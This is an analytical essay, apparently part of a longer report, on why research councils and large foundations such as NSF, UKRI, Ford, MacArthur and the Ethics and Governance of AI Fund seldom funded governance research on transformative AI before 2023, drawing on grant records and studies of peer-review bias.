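Most of the large public programmes on AI and society dealt with systems already in use or close to it. The table gives examples from the United States, Britain and the European Union. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) oversees Britain's research councils.

| Programme | Size | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| NSF and Amazon, fairness in AI, from 2019 | Up to $20m | Technical methods for making AI fairer |
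| UKRI, Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, from 2020 | £33m | Making autonomous systems reliable and worthy of trust |
| UKRI, doctoral training centres in AI, announced in 2022 | £117m | AI for health, the environment, defence and other uses, and responsible AI |
| EU, networks of AI research centres, from 2020 | €50m | Stronger European AI research, including trustworthy AI |

Even the £33 million programme had roughly ten times as much money as GovAI had received from its main funders by July 2022. DARPA, the American military research agency, also ran a four-year programme on explainable AI from 2017.

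NSF came closer to governance in a programme on the future of work, which it announced in 2016 and ended in 2023. In *The Future of Worker Enhancement*, the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge studied the programme's grant abstracts and concluded that it drew on many fields of engineering, while its social scientists mostly supported the engineers' goals instead of questioning them. He suspected that the aim was to make workers more productive for the sake of national economic and military strength, and not necessarily to make them better off.

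Other public money went into training and recruitment. NSF supported graduate training in ethical AI, including a programme at the University of Texas at Austin. Britain's Turing Artificial Intelligence Fellowships, which began in 2019, were partly meant to keep leading AI researchers in the country and attract others from abroad.

It is hard to tell how many smaller awards touched on transformative AI. Web searches of UKRI's award site for "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" turn up no award from before 2023. This is weak evidence that there were none, because search engines index such sites incompletely and applicants may have described the same research in other words. The official summary of Bostrom's European grant, for example, contains neither phrase.

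Some public money also reached the field without a project grant. In the national research assessment that helps set its block grant, Oxford submitted Bostrom's work on existential risk as an example of philosophy that had influenced policy. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* describes his advice to government departments, among others. Nobody can trace how much of the block grant this work earned, or whether any of that money reached Bostrom's institute.

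### The European grant to Bostrom

The European Research Council funds individual scholars to work on subjects they choose. Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (August 2015) announced the council's award to Bostrom. He and his team at the Future of Humanity Institute would look for a better guide to dangerous technologies than the precautionary principle, which recommends holding back until scientists have settled whether something is safe. But the research needed to settle that question can itself be dangerous, as when a laboratory makes a virus more infectious to find out how it might spread.

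The team planned to test its ideas on three cases: geoengineering, biotechnology that people could misuse, and "automation and machine intelligence". By the last reporting period, which ended in March 2021, the team had replaced geoengineering with the study of information that is dangerous to publish. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4* also mentions a workshop on aligning advanced AI with human values and a contribution to *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk.

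CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* lists 14 publications from the grant. Four are mainly about advanced AI:

- a paper by Bostrom on whether AI developers should share their work openly
- a paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn on what policies for superintelligent AI should achieve
- a report by Eric Drexler on how very capable AI might develop as a collection of separate services
- the 2020 proposal for a windfall clause, one of the field's best-known papers

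In a fifth, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe examine whether attackers or defenders gain more as both invest more, which the project connected to AI. If every publication cost the same, AI's share would be 29% to 36% of the grant, or about €0.6 million to €0.7 million. This estimate may be too high because scholars often credit several funders for one paper and Open Philanthropy was also supporting the institute.

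Bostrom had won funding from Musk that summer with a proposal openly about advanced AI, but in the European project AI was one example of a general problem in decision-making. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists it under "Environmental Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", so someone looking for grants on AI could easily miss it.

### Finding a programme that fits

Suppose a political scientist at an American university in 2018 wanted $500,000 to study how rival countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement to slow AI development. The first problem would have been finding a programme to apply to. NSF's fairness programme with Amazon was for technical research, so this project would not have qualified.

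Without a special call, the political scientist could still apply to one of NSF's standing programmes, which accept proposals on subjects that researchers choose. But the proposal would compete with studies of elections, legislatures and wars, which can draw on established methods and data. A special call sets money aside for one subject, so proposals on it compete mainly with each other. Scholars also take a call as a sign that the subject is respectable enough to justify spending months on an application.

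American political scientists had a further reason to be cautious. In 2013 Congress barred the NSF from funding political science unless the research promoted national security or the country's economic interests. The restriction lapsed the next year, but it showed that politicians would interfere with grants they thought frivolous. A proposal to study treaties on AI systems that did not yet exist could have seemed frivolous to them, although the applicant could also have presented it as national security research.

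### How reviewers treat interdisciplinary proposals

NSF usually sends a proposal to between three and ten outside experts. Applicants can suggest reviewers, but the programme officer chooses them. A project on verifying AI agreements needs knowledge of international relations, computer hardware and perhaps law, and few reviewers would know all three. Bammer argued in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* that specialists may judge the part of a proposal in their own field well but be poorly equipped to assess how the proposal combines fields.

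The best evidence on how such proposals fare comes from Australia. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, studied all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's main scheme for basic research from 2010 to 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research field codes and state what percentage of the project belonged to each field they chose. Bromham and colleagues used this information to give each proposal a score, d, from 0 for a single field to 1 for an even mix of very different fields. A project combining biology and art would score higher than one combining biochemistry and genetics. They borrowed the method from biologists, who use it to measure how varied the species in an area are.

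The line that best fitted the results was:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403d))

A single-field proposal had an estimated 20.5% chance of being funded by the council, compared with 14.7% for the most interdisciplinary proposal. The pattern held in nearly all fields and remained after Bromham and colleagues allowed for the type of university and the number of lead researchers.

The study shows a correlation, and its cause is uncertain. Reviewers may have been unfair to interdisciplinary proposals, but the proposals may also have been less focused or weaker on average, as Bromham and colleagues acknowledged. Either way, reducing the chance of funding by about a quarter would make research on AI governance scarcer but would not come close to eliminating it.

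### How reviewers treat novelty

Our political scientist's proposal would also be unusual. NSF asks reviewers to consider whether a project explores creative, original or "potentially transformative" ideas, but an experiment at an American medical school suggests that reviewers may not reward such ideas.

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran the first stage of a real grant competition on hormone-related disease. They collected 150 short proposals and recruited 142 researchers from one school to judge them, some of whom had never published on the disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, which produced 2,130 scores. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was reviewing them.

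Boudreau and colleagues compared the subject keywords of each proposal with those of the reviewer's own publications. Reviewers whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than those whose work was furthest from it. This difference is substantial, because scores typically varied by only 1.7 points once the researchers had adjusted for proposal quality and reviewer harshness. Since they assigned reviewers at random, the closeness itself must have caused the lower scores. They attribute this effect to experts noticing more faults.

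They measured novelty by counting the pairs of keywords in a proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature. The most novel proposals scored 2.67 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for the topic, the author's record and the way the proposal was written. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty raised the score.

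The result for novelty is less secure than the result for expertise, because nobody can assign novelty at random. Without the adjustments, the gap shrinks to 0.25 points, which could easily be chance. The analysis also uses only 689 of the scores, covering about 50 proposals with about 14 reviewers each. Boudreau and colleagues argued that their adjustments captured nearly everything that distinguished one proposal from another, making a hidden cause unlikely. But they could not rule out that very novel projects really were less promising.

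The two findings have opposite implications for AI governance. In 2018 hardly any reviewer would have specialised in transformative AI, so the political scientist might have escaped the detailed criticism that close experts give, but the novelty of the subject would have counted against the proposal. Everyone in the experiment agreed that the disease existed, whereas a reviewer of the political scientist's proposal might have thought transformative AI too speculative or too distant to study. Such doubts may have been the largest obstacle, and the experiment did not test them. Muehlhauser included both among the reasons he gave for researchers' lack of interest.

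A single rejection would have been weak evidence about a proposal's quality. In the experiment, differences between proposals accounted for only 26% of the variation in scores, and differences between reviewers for another 19%. Boudreau and colleagues cite older research finding that between a third and a half of rejected applicants gave up the project. A political scientist who gave up would have had little reason to encourage colleagues to apply.

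### Preliminary results and eligibility

Reviewers often want evidence that a project will work before they pay for it. The seed grants in the competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied were meant partly to help researchers collect early data for later applications to the US National Institutes of Health. NSF's general criteria don't require such data, but reviewers must consider whether the plan has a sound rationale and a way to assess its success. It is hard to say how anyone would assess advice about an AI treaty that governments might need in 20 years.

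The need for early findings was a smaller obstacle for some kinds of governance research than for others. A political scientist could present early findings from nuclear inspections or a survey of AI researchers. A small private grant could pay for this work, much as seed grants do in medicine. Private donors made many such grants, but it is unclear how often the recipients later applied to a research council.

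Some governance groups were nonprofits outside universities, and funders differed in how they treated such groups. NSF could fund American nonprofits, and in September 2021 it gave a research contract to one, the technology nonprofit Meedan, for a project on misinformation. NSF (2022) lists a Meedan employee as the project's leader. Meedan's *Co·Insights wins $5m from the National Science Foundation* names partners at several universities, including Pennsylvania and Rutgers. A small group without such partners would have looked like a much weaker applicant.

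British rules were stricter. A university can normally apply to UKRI, but a charity must first show that it has enough research capacity of its own. UKRI's *Responsible AI UK keystone projects*, a call from after 2022, was open only to organisations that met UKRI's general conditions. These conditions could have been a problem for GovAI after it left Oxford in 2021.

But eligibility rules explain little of the gap, because most of the field's money went to eligible groups. The Future of Humanity Institute, CSER and CSET all belonged to universities, and so did GovAI until 2021. The rules mainly affected independent researchers and small nonprofits, such as AI Impacts, which could not have used much money anyway.

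### Whether the councils were right

The councils may have had good reasons to stay out. Even Open Philanthropy, which could accept many failed grants, had doubts about how useful the research would be. A public body has to defend its choices to taxpayers, and every grant for speculative work leaves less money for projects with clearer benefits.

This defence holds only if the councils considered the subject and decided against it, and there is little sign that they did. A panel ranks the proposals it receives and funds those at the top, so a subject can go unfunded for years without anyone having judged it as a whole. The European Research Council also funded Bostrom's project even though he openly described the threats it addressed as speculative.

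The subject looks less fanciful now than it did in 2015. By 2025 the British government's AI Security Institute was inviting researchers to apply for up to £1 million each through *The Alignment Project*, whose case begins with the benefits and dangers of "transformative AI". But a reviewer in 2015 could not have known how quickly AI would improve, and could reasonably have believed in the danger while doubting that a particular project would reduce it.

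The councils may also have received very few good proposals. The Australian results give a rough idea of how few. Suppose each proposal on transformative AI had a 15% chance of being funded, about the same as the most interdisciplinary proposals in Australia. A council that received 20 of them would have had a 4% chance (0.85^20) of rejecting them all, and one that received five would have had a 44% chance. A council that funded nothing on the subject had therefore probably either received only a handful of proposals or treated them much more harshly than other interdisciplinary work.

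The councils plausibly received only a handful of applications, because the field was so small. Even the Future of Life Institute's first competition drew fewer very strong proposals than Open Philanthropy had expected. Researchers who could get private money also had little reason to spend months on a council application that would probably fail. But the number of applicants depended partly on the councils, since scholars seldom build a career on a subject that their main funders ignore.

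### NSF's safety programme of 2023

In February 2023 NSF opened *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, its first large programme devoted to AI safety. The programme offered $20 million over two years, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it. Projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years, or $1.5 million over four years if they included experiments on a working system.

The programme gives some idea of which obstacles a willing donor could remove. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the money, but NSF ran the peer review and chose the projects. Open Philanthropy could only observe the process and read anonymised reviews, and its employees could not take part in any proposal. A researcher who distrusted Open Philanthropy, or whom it had turned down, could therefore still apply.

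The call also left open whether transformative AI was coming. It covered learning systems in hospitals, courts, vehicles and finance, so a reviewer could support a project out of concern about self-driving car crashes. People worried about more powerful AI also had an interest in some of its topics, such as systems that competently pursue the wrong goal and methods for inspecting a model's internal workings. Bostrom's European grant had similarly combined a broad problem with a specific interest in AI.

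The programme did attract good applicants. After the first deadline, an NSF official said the foundation had received some "fantastic proposals", the Potomac Officers Club reported. The official was promoting the programme before its second deadline, so the remark is not independent evidence of quality. In October 2023 NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, two more than it had planned to fund each year. At least five were about robots, vehicles, power grids or other autonomous systems. Only one, a Harvard project on generative AI, mentioned the long term in its title.

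None of the 11 projects examined laws, institutions or the behaviour of companies, and the rules made it almost impossible to propose one that did. Every proposal had to describe the parts of a learning system, explain in what conditions it would be safe, and include a plan to test this through simulations and prototypes. NSF would return a proposal without review if any of these was missing. Our political scientist could have joined a team of engineers but could not have applied with the original project. Groups outside the United States, including British ones, could not lead a proposal.

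The new programme therefore helped technical researchers a great deal and governance researchers hardly at all. This suggests that the earlier lack of a call had held back technical work. But OpenAI released ChatGPT three months before NSF published the call, and the public attention that followed may also have attracted applicants. That attention is less likely to have caused the programme itself, since NSF and Open Philanthropy had probably spent months agreeing on the terms.

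NSF could have run a similar programme for governance. It later joined other philanthropic partners to spend more than $18 million on the responsible design of technology. The announced awards included projects on training emergency dispatchers with generative AI and on assessing strain on workers' bodies, so this money too went mainly to technology already in use or close to it. It is unclear whether anyone proposed such a partnership on transformative AI before 2023.

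By 2025 technical researchers no longer needed a special call for proposals. NSF's *Characterizing the Meaning of Human Preferences for AI Alignment* records a $599,969 grant, starting that September, from one of the foundation's ordinary computer science programmes. In Britain, the government's notice for *The Alignment Project* says UKRI joined Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences in backing AISI's £15 million fund.

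British support for work outside computer science came through a separate scheme on "systemic" safety, meaning how society can protect itself from AI's risks. The government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* describes the scheme's launch in October 2024 with two parts of UKRI as partners. Its examples were mostly nearer-term problems, such as deepfakes and cyberattacks, but it also covered AI systems that fail unexpectedly. The scheme had £8.5 million, and the government chose Shahar Avin of CSER to lead it, according to *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*. CSER had relied heavily on private donors.

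## Why large foundations chose AI's present harms

Large foundations could fund an unusual subject without convincing a peer-review panel, and by 2017 several of them thought AI needed outside scrutiny. They mostly funded work on present harms, such as biased decisions in courts, misinformation and police surveillance. The main joint effort, the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, started with $27 million and gave about 1% of what it spent to GovAI. The foundations picked problems that matched their existing missions and affected people they already served. Their documents suggest that several knew about catastrophic risk from AI, but contain no sign that any considered funding work on it and decided against it.

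### The Ethics and Governance of AI Fund

Omidyar Network (2017), the philanthropic investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, announced the fund on 10 January 2017. The firm and LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman each committed $10 million. The Knight Foundation, which supports journalism, the arts and local communities, committed $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and investor James Pallotta committed $1 million each. Based on these shares, the fund had an effective number of funders of 3.2, about twice GovAI's.

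The backers wanted lawyers, social scientists, philosophers and faith leaders to help shape AI alongside engineers. They based the fund at the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, and the leaders of both sat on its board with the donors. The Miami Foundation managed the money. A steering committee of 18 people, six of whom could vote, began work in October 2017 and hired Tim Hwang as director.

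The organisers hoped to decide quickly and with little formality, in what they called a "Silicon Valley mindset". The table shows how they awarded the money, according to *Ethics and governance of AI evaluation report* (Etulain, Barry and Horváth, 2022), a review the Miami Foundation commissioned as the money ran out.

| Type of grant | Awards | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly grants to the Harvard and MIT centres | 5 | $14.5m | 62% |
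| Grants found through the contacts of the director and the two centres | 29 | $8.1m | 35% |
| Open call on AI and the news, 2019 | 7 | $0.75m | 3% |

Almost all of the AI fund's money went to organisations that its leaders ran or knew. Knight Foundation's *AI Fund FAQ* said that no open call was planned, though people with AI projects were welcome to get in touch. A governance researcher with no contacts at Harvard or MIT had little chance of funding before 2019, and by then the only open competition was about news.

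The first $7.6 million went to nine organisations in July 2017. In its announcement of the grants, Omidyar Network (2017) named three areas of work: media and the quality of information, criminal justice, and autonomous vehicles. The Harvard and MIT centres received $5.9 million. The other seven recipients shared $1.7 million:

- AI Now, in New York, to study bias, data collection and healthcare
- Data & Society, also in New York, to study the hidden human labour behind automated systems
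- Access Now, in Brussels, to help put the EU's new data protection law into practice
- the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, to study how to make algorithms understandable
- FAT ML, for a research conference on fairness and accountability in machine learning
- ITS Rio and the Digital Asia Hub, to bring Latin American and Asian views into the debate

The work on vehicles included the Media Lab's Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should save in a crash. It had collected 2.5 million responses by early 2017, and a member of a German commission later called the research important to the commission's guidelines for such cars. In criminal justice, the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued in court that defendants should be able to examine the DNA analysis software that implicated them, and a court ordered the software's maker to disclose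 its code to the defence.

Media was the largest subject among grants to organisations other than the two centres. Judging by the project descriptions, about $3.5 million of that $8.8 million paid for journalism, fact-checking or research on misinformation. This matched Knight's long interest in journalism. It also fit the events of 2016, when the backers planned the fund during the Brexit referendum and a US presidential election in which false stories spread widely online.

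The fund's last awards with known dates were in 2019, and the last project finished in 2022. According to Etulain and colleagues, the fund raised $26 million and spent $23.3 million on 39 grantees. They do not list Pallotta among the donors, and Pallotta's $1 million may never have arrived. About a third of the grantees gave examples of informing governments or companies, and a quarter linked specific changes in policy or practice to their work. These results rely heavily on grantees' own accounts. The reviewers interviewed 30 people, 25 of them grantees, and only eight of the 37 organisations they surveyed replied.

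### Its size next to spending on AI strategy

Farquhar forecast that the world would spend $2.14 million on AI strategy in 2017. The fund's first round was more than three times that, although some of those grants covered more than a year. The fund's $23.3 million averages $3.9 million a year over 2017 to 2022, a little under twice the forecast.

A small change in the fund's priorities could therefore have made a big difference to governance research. GovAI received $250,000, or 1.1% of the fund's money. A tenth would have been $2.3 million, enough to pay for all the strategy work in Farquhar's forecast for a year.

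For about two years, these donors had committed more money to AI's social effects than anyone had committed to governing transformative AI. That changed in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy made its first grant to CSET, which was more than twice as much as the fund ever spent.

### MacArthur, Ford and other foundations

The Ford Foundation probably had the largest continuing programme. Its *Technology & Society* (2021) reports an annual budget of $14 million and 118 grantees. It also describes a separate $50 million fund for 2020 to 2022 connected with "public interest technology", Ford's name for putting technical experts to work for governments and nonprofits. The annual budget was larger than the total of Open Philanthropy's 2022 awards that were clearly for governance. But Ford's programme also covered broadband access, net neutrality, privacy and online speech, and Ford did not say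 how much of the budget went to AI.

The MacArthur Foundation helped set up the Partnership on AI and took a seat on its board. *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Sears 2017) lists the problems the foundation thought needed philanthropy's help. Biased systems that hurt disadvantaged groups came first, then systems nobody could understand or hold to account, and then civil rights, civil liberties, security and safety. MacArthur adopted its first strategy for supporting the field in 2020.

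The table is a partial list of what these and other foundations paid for. Adding up the amounts would be misleading, because some cover much more than AI.

| Foundation | Recipient and date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford | Algorithmic Justice League, 2019 and 2021 | $782,000 | Research and art that expose harm from AI |
| Ford | Black in AI, 2021 | $250,000 | More Black researchers in AI |
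| MacArthur | Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), 2021 | $1,000,000 | A new research institute |
| MacArthur | Partnership on AI, 2022 | $750,000 | Support over three years |
| Patrick J. McGovern | Several organisations, January 2022 | $9.7m | Wider access to data and AI |
| Rockefeller | Black in AI and DAIR, March 2022 | Nearly $500,000 | Fighting bias in AI |
| Open Society | A grantee in Britain, 2022–23 | $200,000 | Legal research on regulating AI |

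The Ford figures come from the Ford Foundation's 2019 and 2021 grant records for the Algorithmic Justice League and its record for Black in AI. Separate MacArthur Foundation pages list the awards to DAIR and the Partnership on AI. The McGovern total is from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation's *Foundation awards $9.7M to democratize data and harness the power of AI*. The Rockefeller row relies on Granted AI's copy of the funder's announcement, and the Open Society row relies on DevelopmentAid's copy (2025).

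A well-known group working on present harms could expect support from several of these foundations at once. In 2019 Data & Society had money from Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Open Society, the Sloan Foundation and Luminate, which was founded by Omidyar's organisation. Losing any one of them would probably have hurt it less than losing Open Philanthropy would have hurt GovAI. In Europe, the European AI Fund supported advocacy groups in the same way. Miller's *What we've learned from the 2022 Open Call* announced two years of support for 14 more organisations working on AI policy.

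### How these foundations choose

Foundations with a mission tend to ask how AI affects it. Ford works on inequality, so it asked whether AI made inequality worse. In 2014 a group of civil rights advocates and technologists wrote principles on the use of big data. The education fund of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, an American coalition, had brought them together. Ford, which presents the group as one of its grantees, described the principles as the basis for later efforts against biased algorithms. Such grantees gave Ford access to people who already understood discrimination in policing, lending and advertising. Hewlett's $2 million grant to CSET was likewise for research on AI and cybersecurity, not AI in general.

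A foundation's mission can include preventing catastrophes. In the 1990s, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for work on securing Soviet nuclear weapons. Those weapons existed, governments agreed that they were dangerous, and experts could say what to do about them, but none of this was true of transformative AI in 2017.

Foundations also consider whom they serve. In its programme, Ford names low-income communities, communities of colour, immigrants and people with disabilities as the people technology hurts most. Someone arrested because of a faulty facial recognition match can go to a civil rights group, which can seek funding from Ford. An AI catastrophe would harm almost everyone, including people not yet born, so no particular group has a reason to bring the problem to a foundation. Dafoe made a similar point about governments and companies.

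Foundations also need to show results. The fund gave the Massachusetts branch of the American Civil Liberties Union $500,000, part of which paid for a lawyer to work on face surveillance. The branch credited the grant with helping it win bans in several towns and cities (eight, by the evaluation's count). A programme officer can report those bans to trustees. If the same $500,000 had paid for research on how rival countries could verify an AI treaty, the best result might have been a treaty many years later, or a disaster that nobody knew the research had prevented.

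Etulain and colleagues advised future funders to set a few specific, measurable goals at the start and review progress every three or six months, which would have increased the pressure for visible results. Yet their evaluation suggests that the fund itself did not choose projects this way. It never had an explicit account of how its grants would lead to change, so the evaluators had to reconstruct one. They also accepted that a new field needs exploratory work whose benefits come late. The need for visible results probably mattered more at foundations with stricter reporting than at this fund.

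Staff and advisers tend to find projects among people they know. The fund's principals included two leaders of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and Danielle Citron, a law professor. None of them came from a group that mainly studied catastrophic risk. Ford described its team as deeply embedded in its field and cited its partners' historic ties with human rights movements. These documents describe partners more than the careers of programme officers, so they are only indirect evidence of what the staff knew or preferred.

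### The case for putting present harms first

The funders' main argument was that people were already being hurt. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in software that courts used to predict who would commit another crime. Hoffman said it was urgent to make sure AI did more good than harm, because it could affect decisions about health, education and justice while its data and code stayed largely invisible. A foundation that paid to investigate a system like the courts' software knew the system existed and had a fair idea of how to fix it.

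People worried about transformative AI could accept all of this but reply that the size of a harm matters too. If transformative AI was as likely as Karnofsky thought, preparing for it would deserve money even if nobody had been hurt yet. The two sides would still disagree about whether research could do any good so early. The foundations had a better case on that question, since even Open Philanthropy's Muehlhauser doubted that anyone knew which policies would help.

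Another argument was for acting early. Omidyar wanted ethics and accountability considered from the first stages of design, before companies settled into bad habits. Governments that learned to inspect and restrict simple systems would be better prepared for powerful ones, so even someone who cares mainly about the future has a reason to work on present harms. But rules on facial recognition would do little to stop two countries from racing to build a dangerous system.

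The fund's leaders also saw it as a counterweight to the technology companies, which had more money, data and researchers than any university. Jonathan Zittrain of the Berkman Klein Center worried that advances would come from whoever had the most data or PhDs. This is a good reason for foundations to fund independent research on AI, but it does not favour research on present harms, because a company trying to build artificial general intelligence needs independent critics at least as much as one selling advertising.

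Some people went further and argued that talk of catastrophe did damage by drawing attention away from present harms. In 2016, before the fund existed, AI Now co-founder Kate Crawford wrote in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was a distraction from AI that was already making inequality worse. The funders did not use this argument in their 2017 announcements.

After 2022, Sears and Castleberry of the MacArthur Foundation described AI company leaders as swinging between claims that AI will solve the world's problems and warnings that it threatens humanity's future. They saw both as part of a vision that helps the companies gather power by making their plans seem inevitable. On this view, a warning about catastrophe can work as advertising, because it presents the product to investors and governments as immensely powerful.

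The claim that existential risk distracts people from AI's present harms is partly empirical, and the evidence for it is weak. In survey experiments published in 2025, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about present harms. But the experiments tested only public opinion. The claim is more plausible for a legislature that can pass only one AI bill in a session and has to choose which harms to address.

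It is less plausible that concern about transformative AI drew money away from present harms. Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn gave because they were worried about transformative AI, and nothing suggests they would otherwise have given the same sums to groups fighting biased algorithms. Funding for present harms also continued after public interest in catastrophe surged in 2023. That November, ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Open Society, announced a joint effort on AI in the public interest. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* says the ten already had $200 million invested in such work.

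The companies' motives don't settle whether the danger is real. Bostrom and Rees were warning about it from universities years before the boom in AI products. Critics had also accused companies of using research on ethics and fairness to avoid regulation, so if a company's approval were enough to discredit a subject, it would discredit that research too.

### Whether the foundations considered catastrophic risk

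None of the published documents from 2017 to 2022 contains a comparison of catastrophic risk with other problems, or a reason for rejecting it, such as the danger being too unlikely or the research too weak. A foundation that had considered the risk and rejected it might have left a memo with that kind of reasoning.

The leaders of the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund seem to have heard of transformative AI. MIT News' *MIT Media Lab to participate in $27 million initiative on AI ethics* said the board planned to include Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, among its expert advisers. It also quoted Iyad Rahwan, a Media Lab researcher, who thought AI could disrupt the world as much as the industrial revolution had. That is close to Open Philanthropy's definition of transformative AI. But Rahwan's examples were transport and jobs, which may be a case of the misunderstanding Muehlhauser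 complained about.

The two centres also left room for long-term questions. MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* mentions both "short- and long-term questions" about AI's social impact. Under its later name, the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, the fund said it was concentrating on the "near-term arenas" where it expected AI to matter most. This wording suggests that it had some idea of what it was leaving for later. But the fund's FAQ listed five other AI initiatives whose work it admired, and none was mainly about catastrophic risk.

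The documents best fit the explanation that these funders knew about catastrophic risk but never had to decide about it. They had asked how AI was affecting justice, the media and civil rights, and found more than enough to fund. Ford's 2021 description of its programme does not mention catastrophic risk, so it is harder to tell whether anyone there had considered it. MacArthur's later strategy shows some hostility to talk of catastrophe, but even there Sears and Castleberry question why companies raise the subject and do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

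This evidence comes only from what the foundations chose to publish. Foundations seldom disclose the options their boards turned down, and Open Philanthropy was unusual in explaining its doubts at length. Private minutes could show a real debate, or a dislike of effective altruism that nobody wanted to state publicly.

A foundation that had studied the risk and dismissed it would have needed better evidence to change its mind, but one that had never considered the risk might have responded to a good proposal from somebody its staff trusted, as Leverhulme and Templeton did.

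### Work that served both concerns

The two kinds of research sometimes overlapped, and some grants would have made sense to either kind of funder. GovAI used its $250,000 for surveys and forecasts of what AI experts expected. The British government later cited GovAI's work in a reply to a parliamentary committee, the sort of result conventional foundations like to see.

The Leverhulme Centre received $252,291 for its work on making algorithms understandable. The immediate reason was the EU's data protection law, which was about to take effect. The same methods also interest people who worry about advanced AI, because they want to check what a powerful system is doing before they trust it. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had helped lead Cambridge's bid for the centre, co-wrote one of the resulting papers, on finding interpretable representations inside neural networks.

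Two more grants dealt with relations between states. Harvard's programme on international law and armed conflict received $280,685 and studied the use of algorithms in war. New America, a Washington think tank, received $250,000 for DigiChina, which translated and analysed Chinese technology policy. Dafoe had also proposed using Future of Life Institute money to study Chinese AI policy.

These four grants to smaller grantees total about $1.03 million, or 4.4% of what the fund spent. Counting all of it as support for transformative AI governance is generous, since most of the work was about existing technology. Some of the $14.5 million for Harvard and MIT may also count. For example, Harvard's Berkman Klein Center advised the group that drafted the OECD's AI principles, which 42 countries adopted.

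General support could also fund both kinds of work. The MacArthur Foundation lists "Safety Critical AI" as one of the Partnership on AI's five programmes, alongside fairness, labour, inclusive research and the media. In its 2022 round, the McGovern Foundation gave $750,000 to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, partly for research on foundation models, the large systems that many people concerned about transformative AI were watching most closely.

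The two sets of funders have since come to pay for more similar work, though their reasons still differ. The MacArthur Foundation's newer strategy supports independent tests and audits of AI systems, which researchers concerned about catastrophe also want. MacArthur has also promised AI Now $2 million for work on AI and national security, a subject that CSET had been studying with Open Philanthropy's money since 2019.

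## Whether effective altruism and its largest funder kept others away

Foundations may have had unpublished reasons for avoiding this research. The field's links to effective altruism or longtermism may have deterred mainstream funders. There may also have been crowding out, with funders who thought the subject worthwhile staying away because Open Philanthropy seemed to have it covered. Both probably happened in some cases, but neither explains much of the shortage of funders before 2023. Many conventional funders had chosen other subjects before effective altruism was widely known or Open Philanthropy had spent much on AI. The documented cases of crowding out involve donors already close to the movement.

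### The order of events

If deterrence was the main cause, conventional funders should have been more willing to fund this research before effective altruism became well known than afterwards. They should also have rejected groups with ties to the movement while funding similar work elsewhere. If crowding out was the main cause, they should have reduced their funding as Open Philanthropy's spending grew.

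The shortage of money is older than both effective altruism and its largest funder. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter by Campos and Schiff on donors worried about extreme risks from AI, dates the name "effective altruism" to 2011. By then the Future of Humanity Institute had existed for six years and was already short of money.

Open Philanthropy was still a small funder of AI work when several large foundations chose their subjects. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* put its total AI funding at about $7.5 million in September 2016. Four months later, the backers of the Ethics and Governance of AI Fund announced more than three times as much. Campos and Schiff report that Open Philanthropy's total had reached $330 million by 2023.

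| Date | What conventional funders did | Open Philanthropy's AI grants by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Leverhulme, Templeton and the European Research Council backed projects led by Huw Price or Nick Bostrom | About $1.2m, added to the Future of Life Institute's round |
| January 2017 | Omidyar, Knight, Hewlett and others announced a fund that went mostly to present harms | About $7.5m by the previous September |
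| November 2019 | Hewlett gave CSET $2m | $55m to CSET alone |
| February 2023 | The National Science Foundation opened a safety programme that Open Philanthropy helped to pay for | Up to $330m |

The 2015 grants are some evidence against the idea that effective altruism deterred other funders, because Bostrom's institute was one of the places where the movement's ideas about AI developed. GovAI also received a grant from the AI ethics fund while it was still part of that institute. Conventional funders could therefore accept ties to the movement when a project suited them. But rejected proposals stay private, so a few successes can't show how often the same ties led funders to turn a project down.

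A fairer test would compare applicants with and without ties who proposed the same research, but there were too few without ties. In 2016 Karnofsky observed that most organisations trying to reduce the risks of advanced AI were connected to effective altruism.

### What foundation staff thought of effective altruism

*The Lack of EA in US Private Foundations* (Kyle Smith, 2024) provides the most direct evidence of hostility. Smith, an accounting professor at Mississippi State University, helped interview staff at 20 American foundations, each with assets of more than $100 million, for a study of how they used information on charities' effectiveness. Smith had not planned to ask about effective altruism but often did.

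Some of the staff knew a little about effective altruism, and most of those had a poor opinion of it. None said it had influenced their foundation. Smith estimated that about a quarter of those interviewed were openly hostile to it influencing their grants, and the rest were neutral. Smith had no obvious motive to exaggerate their dislike, having hoped to win such foundations over and proposed a new organisation for that purpose in *Org Proposal*.

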